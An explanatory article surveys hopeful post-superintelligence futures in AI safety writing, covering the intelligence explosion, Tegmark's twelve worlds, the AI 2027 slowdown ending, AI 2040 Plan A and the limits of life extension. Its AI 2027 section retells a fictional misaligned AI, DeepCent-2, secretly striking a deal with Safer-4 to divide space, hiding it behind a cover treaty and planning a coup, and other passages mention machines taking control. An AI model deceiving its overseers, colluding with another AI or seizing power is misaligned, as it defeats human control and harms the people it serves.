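# Hopeful futures after superintelligence: long life, space settlement and property in AI safety writing

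## What do AI safety writers mean by a good outcome?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most writing in the field is about failure, but some of its writers have also described success. In their accounts, people stop dying of old age, machines carry civilisation to other stars and galaxies, and today's owners, laws and states last long enough for people to enjoy the result. These accounts range from academic papers to fictional histories of the coming decades, and they belong to a line of writing more than thirty years old.

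### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and alignment

These futures depend on superintelligence, which does not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, sound judgement and social skills. Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because although it can do things no individual can, it is not a single mind and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can.

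The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because designing AI is intellectual work. In a 1965 passage that Bostrom quotes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

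*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the argument; its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which reflects both the growth in research labour and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates while *r* stays above 1. The estimates the paper relies on range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* held at those levels after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a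 half, so that a year's worth of advances at today's speed would take about five weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Toby Ord is more sceptical of the extreme case, in which growth would go to infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that this would require the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that people still chose the research goals and validated the results in August 2026.

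Hopeful writers value an intelligence explosion for the research labour it would supply. Chan and colleagues expect that it could bring medical cures, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades sooner than otherwise. They also say that laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow technology down even if AI systems were generally superhuman.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, its users or humanity intend. Writers differ on which of these it should be, and therefore on what counts as success. Bostrom described two ways for the creators of a superintelligence to go wrong. In one, well-meaning programmers give it the wrong goal by mistake, and it turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the other, the programmers deliberately build a machine that serves only themselves, which is aligned with its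 makers but a disaster for nearly everyone else. Bostrom also worried about a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people now would judge desirable but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost. In this literature, then, a good outcome requires more than survival and an obedient machine.

### Why people who warn of catastrophe also describe success

People who write about AI safety commonly believe both that AI might destroy humanity and that it could bring about a utopia. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, went on *The Daily Show* to warn that AI might destroy humanity. When the host, Jon Stewart, made fun of the "future utopia" that the industry promises, Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it. Ezra Klein describes the exchange as a curious clash between two views of the future in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати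 от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of an essay for the *New York Times*.

One reason to describe a good outcome is to show how much could be lost. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that the ceiling for growth is surprisingly high, which makes it especially important not to squander the potential. They argue from the same premise that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI has a claim to a share of the benefits of superintelligence, because she will bear her share of the risk. Working out what her share of the benefits amounts to requires some account of what they are.

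Policy also needs a target. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that companies are racing towards superintelligence while almost nobody asks what happens if they succeed. He thinks it won't be enough to solve the most urgent problem first and then the next, because many huge problems will arrive together, and someone will have to choose between speeding AI up to cure disease and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, written by an employee in a personal capacity, similarly argues that people can decide wisely at every step and still end up somewhere they did not want to be. The employee thinks Silicon Valley has many positive visions of technology, from flying cars to fusion, but no positive vision of the institutions that would go with it. Stephen Cave (2026)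 also holds that averting apocalypse is not enough, in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute.

If designers must choose a superintelligence's goal, they need some idea of what they want from it, even if that idea is only a procedure. In 2003, Bostrom suggested asking the system to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had thought about them for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. MacAskill is wary of anything more specific. He argues that every generation's utopias have looked dreadful to its descendants, and he would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society is likely to reach a very good future.

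### Four claims in one sentence

Hopeful writing tends to conflate four claims: that an outcome is possible, that it is likely, that it would be good, and that people should aim for it. One example is the sentence "People alive today will live for thousands of years."

As a claim about possibility, it means that no law of nature forbids such a life and that some series of steps would lead to it. Bostrom named two routes: molecular-scale medicine, which might stop and reverse ageing, and mind uploading, in which a computer might run a person's mind after a detailed scan of the brain. Critics of the first route have to find a physical or biological barrier. Mind uploading is also open to a philosophical objection, because a critic can accept that all the engineering would work and still deny that the mind on the computer is the same person.

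A forecast also requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that it is aligned, that the medicine or the scan works in time, and that the people in question have access to it. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. Writers often state the later steps and assume the earlier ones. Bostrom and colleagues think that freedom from ageing and from most accidents would plausibly come soon after superintelligence, but they say that they assume superintelligence and do not argue that it is probable. Quoting only the first statement would misrepresent a conditional claim as a prediction.

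Experiments can't settle whether such a life would be good. Even if it were certain to arrive, it could be tedious, or it could be wonderful for the few who got it but bad for everyone who had to live under them.

The recommendation is the furthest from the evidence because it compares courses of action, with their drawbacks and dangers. Two people can agree that a very long life is possible, likely and good, yet disagree about when to build superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues point out that someone who cares greatly about personal survival may want it soon enough to be saved by it. Someone who gives little weight to years in the far future may prefer to delay it until death is near, since its arrival might bring a period of heightened risk. Bostrom's own advice in 2003 was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued for speed because he expected advanced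 nanotechnology to be dangerous and thought humanity would be safer facing it with a superintelligence already at hand, a reason that does not depend on long life.

The same paper links the first claim to the second with a premise that is easy to miss. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology that people can now foresee. Anyone who accepts this can treat a list of possible technologies as a list of forecasts. His list included the end of ageing, self-reproducing interstellar probes, uploading and the revival of frozen bodies. The premise may be true, but it depends on how much of technological development consists of thinking, and the frictions that Chan and colleagues describe are reasons to doubt it.

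### From the extropians to the company essays

Hopes for long life, space settlement and free markets are older than the warnings about superintelligence. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present human condition. Four years later they founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list drew in the economist Robin Hanson, among others. The first principle in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), "Boundless Expansion", covers an unlimited lifespan and growth into the universe. The fifth, "Spontaneous Order", commends free markets. Artificial intelligence appears as one item in a long list of helpful technologies. The Observer (1995) presented these hopes to British readers as a package of space travel, immortality and an end to big government.

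People disagreed from early on about how far the politics was part of extropianism. Bostrom wrote to the list in 1997 that extropians were transhumanists who also believed in something like anarcho-capitalism. Max More objected, and Bostrom apologised for the mistake in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997). More himself later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known people warning of extinction, started out as an enthusiast on the same list. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced a web page on the "Singularity", the moment when minds smarter than human ones appear. The page explained why it was futile to discuss life afterwards and offered an interim meaning of life, which was to get there as fast as possible. In January 2000, he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that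 the future he sketched was not meant as speculation and that he intended to spend his life making it real. According to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already asking whether such a mind would benefit the world and what design would make it benevolent. He thus first treated safety as a requirement for a future he already hoped for.

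Bostrom took an academic approach. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to rid transhumanism of what some critics called its cultishness, and his 2003 paper discussed both the rewards and the dangers of superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public. It is best known for its account of the danger, but Bostrom and colleagues cite it both for the risk of extinction and for an estimate of how many digital minds the reachable stars could support.

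Company leaders have since taken up the theme. MacAskill names *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the longest treatment, and also cites two essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI. He finds that they describe cures, prosperity and good education but explain little about how society would work, and he doubts that AGI would change the world only by making it richer and healthier. AI 2027 (2025) and AI 2040: Plan A (2026), both from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, present dated scenarios. By November 2026, warnings and promises could come from the same company. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saying that people might lose control of superintelligence and also that the industry could build a future with more agency for everyone.

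### Why long life, space and property come together

Each promise, as More saw it, was to remove a limit on lifespan, on energy and matter, or on what individuals may do without state interference. He expected human ingenuity and free markets to remove these limits. In later writing, it is mainly machine labour that removes them.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a future in which cheap machines take over nearly all human work, including research, and technology approaches the limits set by nature. This opens the resources of space to self-replicating craft and allows great improvements in health and lifespan. They also calculate that paying every person on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output would require that output to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That takes roughly six doublings. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over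 the past century, so at that rate six doublings would take some two centuries. Hanson has argued that with human-level machine intelligence a doubling might take a year or even a month.

The promises also depend on one another. A person who lives for ten thousand years needs food throughout, or electricity and computing hardware if they are an upload. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, wages will not pay for this. The income has to come from capital or a guaranteed allowance, and either is only as secure as the rule that protects it. Long life in turn makes distant property matter, because settling the galaxies would take an immense amount of time. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who expect to be alive at the end have a reason to care about the proceeds. They also note that capital is easier to keep or bequeath than talent, and an owner who does not die can keep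 it for a very long time.

Long life, space settlement and private property depend on each other less than they seem to. Probes can spread through space whether or not anyone on Earth is immortal, and long life doesn't require private property in its present form. Bostrom thought in 2003 that if the benefits were vast, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, and a benevolent superintelligence could hand out the shares. A long-lived person needs a secure claim on some resources, but it is uncertain whether company shares from 2026 will provide one.

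Property also depends on people continuing to honour it, unlike a cure for ageing or a design for a space probe, which research alone might produce. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might bring a more stable social order, or more reliable ways for people to commit themselves, so that decisions made soon would have predictable effects far into the future. But they think it could also redistribute wealth so drastically, breaking contracts and property rights on a large scale, that owners could not protect themselves by diversifying their investments. Automated policing might let a regime stay in power without public support. Even if every contract were honoured, competition might lead owners to hand their businesses over to machines that run them better, and the OpenAI employee fears that the market would eventually serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

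## What happens in the best-known hopeful scenarios?

Max Tegmark asked in *Life 3.0* (2017) whether anyone would still honour property rights once machines had overtaken people. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. One chapter of his book sketches twelve worlds that might follow superintelligence, or humanity's failure to build it. He gave them no probabilities and found drawbacks in all of them. He wanted readers to decide which they would prefer.

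### Tegmark's twelve worlds

In three of the scenarios, nobody builds superintelligence because people destroy themselves first, a surveillance state bans the research, or society gives up modern technology. In another, a single superintelligence exists only to stop anyone from building a second. Machines might also exterminate people, replace them gently as their descendants, or keep a few of them like animals in a zoo. In some of the gentler scenarios, a superintelligence still controls people or is controlled by them. It might rule openly as a benevolent dictator, help people secretly so that they still feel in charge, or work in captivity for whoever controls it.

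The other two sketches are utopias with opposite rules about property. In the egalitarian one, people abolish property. Robots make the goods, designs are free for anyone to copy, and everyone has a guaranteed income. Tegmark worries that nothing in this world stops somebody from building a superintelligence, which could end the arrangement.

In the libertarian utopia, superintelligent machines exist and the protection of private property is the only law. The Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones are vast factories and computing centres with no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots, uploads and cyborgs (people with machine parts). Human-only zones ban any machine as intelligent as a person, and life there resembles life today, except that people are richer and have cures for most diseases. Only a small minority of people choose to live there, and they understand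 little of what happens elsewhere, though many are happy.

The machines own most of the wealth, and Tegmark says the gap between them and the people in the human-only zones is far larger than the gap between Bill Gates and a beggar. This does those people little harm because the two economies hardly trade. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing people own that machines want to buy, so its price is enormous. Most landowners there have sold a small part of their land in return for a permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants, so they don't have to work. People who owned no land when the machines arrived can't make this deal.

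The human-only zones survive because groups of people agreed early on never to sell land there to non-humans. The most traditional part of this free-market world therefore depends on restricting the market, and Tegmark thought the restriction might not last. Machines with superhuman powers of persuasion could talk people into repealing it. A parent might sell land to save a sick child. Birth rates might also fall among comfortable and well-entertained people until nobody was left after a few thousand years.

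Tegmark also doubted that the machines would respect human property. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested that they would protect people out of gratitude to their creators. Tegmark answered that people owe their intelligence to their genes but still use birth control, which prevents those genes from being passed on. The libertarian utopia might therefore be possible if its most powerful inhabitants respected property rights, but they would have no need to, and Tegmark did not explain how anyone would get them to do so.

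### The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027

Tegmark's sketches have no dates, and most of them start after the difficult transition is over. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in the years between with a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They first wrote the "race" ending, in which humanity dies out, and then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. They say in their notes that the hopeful branch was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

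The branch begins in late 2027, when OpenBrain finds that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. OpenBrain goes back to an older design whose reasoning people can read. The first result, Safer-1, is misaligned too, but researchers can see which training methods change its goals and which only change its behaviour. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and helps them check Safer-3. In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. Almost half a million copies of Safer-4 do AI research at 40 times human speed. The human researchers can no longer follow the work, and they know that if Safer-4 is misaligned they will find out too late, but they carry on because DeepCent is close behind.

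An Oversight Committee controls these systems. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee must agree to any change to the AIs' written goals. Every member can read the records of the others' dealings with the AIs, so that nobody can plot against the rest with superhuman help. Voters hear little about the committee. When they ask during the 2028 campaign who controls the AIs, the Vice President speaks of national security experts and technocrats.

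In the hopeful ending, the Chinese superintelligence DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 in July 2028. DeepCent-2 is misaligned. It cares about neither China nor human welfare, and wants resources for endless research. Safer-4 wants to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. The two agree that Safer-4 will permanently own most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, with a few extra per cent for DeepCent-2 if it helps overthrow the Chinese government. They hide the deal behind a public peace treaty. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can only run an AI built to enforce the deal, regardless of any later orders it receives. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only the cover story.

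In *AI 2027*, the Vice President wins the election, and economic growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude within a few years. At that rate, an economy that takes about twenty years to double today would double in about eight months. By 2029 there is fusion power, many diseases have cures, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Wealth also becomes far more unequal. Many people who held the right AI shares become billionaires, and billionaires become trillionaires. Everyone has enough, but ordinary people are even less able to afford scarce things such as penthouses in Manhattan. The few people who control the AIs still rank above the richest tycoon.

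Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the superintelligences have planned for years. Most countries join a federal world government called the United Nations and obviously controlled by the United States. Rockets start launching, and people settle the solar system and prepare to go beyond it. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave some of the largest decisions open, including how to divide property in space among people and whether anyone may upload their brain and make unlimited copies. They expect the long run to be very positive for most people compared with what those people expected in 2025, and they refer readers to Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* for a discussion of what it might be like.

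Kokotajlo and colleagues also leave open who rules. The committee could not hold the real power forever while elections carried on as before, because voters would eventually notice and demand it back. If members disagreed among themselves, control might pass to Congress and then to the public. If the ambitious members won, the committee could use its AIs to end democracy, perhaps while keeping up the appearance of it, and could probably keep power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, gives a darker account of the same story, describing the two endings at the start as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

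AI 2027 presents its slowdown ending as a forecast of how humanity might muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and virtuous people winning power struggles. It does not recommend the ending as a plan or endorse many of the actions in it, but it says that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something similar.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Some readers complained that *AI 2027* described what might happen but not what to do about it. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors responded in July 2026 with a second year-by-year story, *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project. They named it Plan A because they mean it as a recommendation. They think superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, whereas in the story governments follow it and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, which published an interview with Kokotajlo,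 he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, retells the plot of Plan A, which he helped write, and stresses that the opinions are his own. He also co-wrote AI 2027. The story's premise is that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it would in reality and tries to thwart America when it has reason to.

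By 2028 AI dominates the American presidential election, and in 2029 the new government proposes a joint system of regulation to China. China has its own fears about the speed of AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, and move them to sites where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of all chips.

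The remaining 1.5 per cent is one reason for a deadline. AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid that many chips and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, so a small hidden laboratory could eventually do what now takes a city-sized data centre. Treaties also end eventually. Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms agreements going for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026. Alexander concludes that people should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

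From the early 2030s, both countries therefore gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. Private companies still build the systems, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. The plan is to put millions or billions of these AIs to work on alignment and most of the world's other problems. Alexander speaks of spending about ten years this way, but the story's dates leave only about five.

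Meanwhile these AIs take over most office work. By the mid-2030s the American economy is doubling roughly every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, according to the interview with Kokotajlo. People live on a "citizen's dividend", a basic income tied to the amount of computing power in the economy. It rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, both adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

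Those two figures imply that the dividend doubles every four months. Paying $1.6 million a year to about 340 million Americans would cost some $540 trillion, around eighteen times American output in the mid-2020s. An economy that doubled every year would need more than four years to grow that much, so the boom would have to begin very early in the decade and the dividend would have to take up a large part of output. How much the money would buy depends on the price adjustment, because some things become almost free and others, such as land, do not. According to a note in the scenario, which a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's announcement, world output and the average person's real wealth both rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. That figure is easier to interpret, and it is far more growth than Bostrom and colleagues' worldwide payment of $40,000 a year would need.

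Growth at this speed could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years, and America could then crush China. In the story, governments deal with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them can monitor. The story also includes cures for cancer by 2035.

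Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, the power to stop someone from seizing the state or starting a nuclear war. Elected politicians and the Chinese leadership keep the policy layer, which covers everyday decisions. If a president tried to launch missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The argument for the handover is that the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken agreement, come from people, so the final say over weapons should go to AIs that will not misuse it.

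Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is mainly to keep the story moving. If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them the time, and he adds in passing that people will probably have conquered ageing by then. In the story, the superintelligences then help human governments plan a future in space. AI Futures Project moved the division of galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

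### What the scenarios take for granted

All three worlds depend on superintelligence that is aligned, or at least leaves people alone, and none of the accounts shows how to get it. Tegmark's libertarian utopia starts after the machines have agreed to respect property. In AI 2027, researchers find a working training method within about two months, and AIs write most of the safety tests for their successors. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that their technical assumptions are optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes the slowdown ending as a desperate last attempt that shows success is possible in theory.

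Plan A gives people more time and far more researchers to work on alignment, which helps but does not guarantee a solution. Alexander hopes that in the best case people could replace today's systems with mathematical ones and prove them safe. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project describes private companies solving alignment step by step while regulators set minimum standards. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He still expects people working on alignment with AI help to settle on wrong answers, and thinks the plan's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

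The last step of Plan A requires AIs that not only obey but also help settle philosophical questions about what the future should contain. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author agrees that this philosophical competence may be very hard to build and may not come by default, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

These scenarios are also hopeful about politics. In AI 2027, enough committee members vote to keep an election fair. Plan A assumes as a ground rule that America acts wisely. Alexander suggests one way this could happen, in which AI forecasters become so trustworthy that voters and politicians follow their advice. But people would be relying on that advice during years when, according to the plan, they cannot yet be sure the AIs are aligned. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement lists other political assumptions. By 2028, American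 leaders would have to see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem, and the government would have to leave AI companies in private hands despite public anger at them and its legal powers to take them over.

Another assumption is that machines can quickly replace human labour almost everywhere. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of Plan A whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it hard to fault the plan's conclusions once he granted this, very rapid AI progress and good world government, but he has no idea whether any of these assumptions is true. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole story so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That is reasonable, because rival governments could want to monitor each other's chips even if nobody received a million dollars a year.

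The scenarios contain less argument for the survival of present-day property than for their other claims. In AI 2027, share prices rise enormously and shareholders keep the gains, apart from taxes. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) objects that under Plan A, permanent rights over cosmic resources end up reflecting the distribution of wealth before AGI. Tegmark does ask why anyone with the power to take property would leave it alone.

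The four kinds of claim are harder to separate when a plan is written as a story. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, told its authors that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. For instance, the authors want the dividend, but they include Chinese cheating because they think people should expect it. The table gives only each scenario's main claim.

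| Scenario | Year | Kind of claim | Who rules | Ageing | Space | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Published 2017; no date for the events | A possibility for readers to judge | Superintelligent machines, whose only law protects property | Cures for most diseases; uploading for some people | In a separate chapter of the book | People keep theirs; machines own most of the wealth |
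| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Published 2025; superintelligence in April 2028 | A forecast of how things might go well, not a recommendation | The Oversight Committee, which may or may not give up its power | Cures for many diseases; no end of ageing shown | Settlement of the solar system from about 2030; two AIs divide the resources beyond Earth | Shareholders keep their gains; inequality soars; basic income for the rest |
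| Plan A, from AI Futures Project | Published 2026; superintelligence in 2040 | A recommendation | Governments decide policy; from about 2040 AIs can block coups and nuclear war | Probably conquered, in Alexander's view | Settlement of other galaxies after 2040 | Citizen's dividend; earlier wealth carries over into rights in space |

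## Could superintelligence end ageing and most death?

Scott Alexander predicts that people will conquer ageing, but he does not mean that they will live for ever. "Immortality" can mean three different things. People might stop ageing but still die in accidents. They might also recover from fatal accidents, if a computer could run a stored copy of their mind. Or they might live for ever, which neither an end to ageing nor a stored copy would guarantee.

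### Life without ageing

An adult's yearly risk of dying now doubles roughly every eight years. For someone who stopped ageing, it would stay constant. If *m* is that risk, the chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and the expected remaining life is 1/*m* years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes *m* from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. Their expected remaining life without ageing would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

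This is an average, and individual lifespans would vary widely. About 7 per cent of people would die in the first hundred years and half within the first thousand, while roughly one in 1,100 would reach 10,000. Small differences in risk change the average considerably. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05 to 0.08 per cent for this age group, which corresponds to average lifespans of 2,000 to 1,250 years.

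Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure. Most deaths at that age have external causes, and a superintelligence might prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides. But death rates from peaceful countries hardly reflect disasters that kill a large part of the population at once. An extra 0.1 per cent yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, for example, would cut the average to about 600 years. People who did not age would therefore have a much greater personal interest in lasting peace.

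### Backups and endless life

A backup would protect against accidents by letting a computer restart a person's mind from an earlier scan. This requires mind uploading. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond the first five to ten years of powerful AI. The restored person would have no memory of anything after the last scan, and might not count as the same person.

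Suppose someone keeps three copies of themselves in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing all three in one year would be one in a million, so the person could expect to last about a million years. But a war, a fault in shared software or a government order could destroy every copy, and how long the person lived would depend largely on shared risks like these.

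Endless life is much harder. Any constant risk of death, however small, makes death certain in the end. To have a chance of living for ever, a person would need that risk to keep falling. If it started at 0.07 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance of never dying would be about 90 per cent.

Even then, a mind would eventually run out of usable energy. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which Amodei lists among the physical limits that no intelligence can remove. A mind with finite memory must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones, or stop having new thoughts. Each erasure turns some usable energy into waste heat, and the reachable universe contains a finite amount of usable energy. The minimum falls with temperature, so a mind could get more erasures from the same supply by waiting for the universe to cool. In standard cosmology,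 however, accelerating expansion keeps the temperature slightly above absolute zero, so the total number of erasures is finite. This limit is too distant to affect lives of thousands or even millions of years, but it rules out living for ever under known physics.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's essay, published in October 2024, contains the most detailed argument from an AI company leader that AI could bring the end of ageing close. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines it doing everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants. He thinks biologists who doubt AI because they see it as only a tool for analysing their data are considering the wrong kind of system.

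Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Since many discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

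He does not expect it to happen faster, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, some experiments have to follow others, and good data are scarce. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. He grants that regulation slows clinical trials but blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well.

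The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says himself. CRISPR shows that a discovery can go unused for decades, but nobody knows how many other discoveries like it there are. The vaccine is also a poor guide to trials of drugs against ageing, because its benefits showed up within months, whereas ageing takes decades. Amodei thinks the greatest need may be for reliable biomarkers, measurements in the body that would show quickly whether a drug slows ageing. A drug would have to be unable to improve them without also slowing ageing. Researchers would still have to check the biomarkers against how long people lived, which is slow however clever the researchers are.

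Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. But that was a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring people to 110. Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which can't be repeated. His biological evidence is more relevant. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and some turtles live for 200 years. These cases suggest that no general law of biology fixes the human lifespan at its current length, though they don't provide a treatment.

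Amodei writes that once people live to 150, they might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than one year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes, so death from old age keeps receding. The biologist Aubrey de Grey was using the term two decades earlier. A treatment that gave a 70-year-old another 20 healthy years would be enough if researchers used those years to find the next one. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey objected to fellow scientists who reassured the public that medicine could lengthen life by only about 30 per cent. He agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, a critic of life extension, that modest success in science often leads to far more. Amodei is more cautious and says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible.

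### What slowing gains in life expectancy show

The record of the past three decades is much less encouraging. In their 2024 *Nature Aging* paper, "Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century", S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and his colleagues examined life expectancy in the eight countries where people live longest, in Hong Kong and in the United States. In the longest-living populations, it had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky had argued in 1990 that the ceiling on life expectancy was around 85.

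The data run to 2019, so the gain was about 0.22 years per calendar year. Olshansky and colleagues count a gain of 0.3 as radical life extension, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* on the longevity site Lifespan.io. Even in Hong Kong, they expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* puts the American figures at 3.1 per cent for girls and 1.3 per cent for boys. The biologist William Mair notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not.

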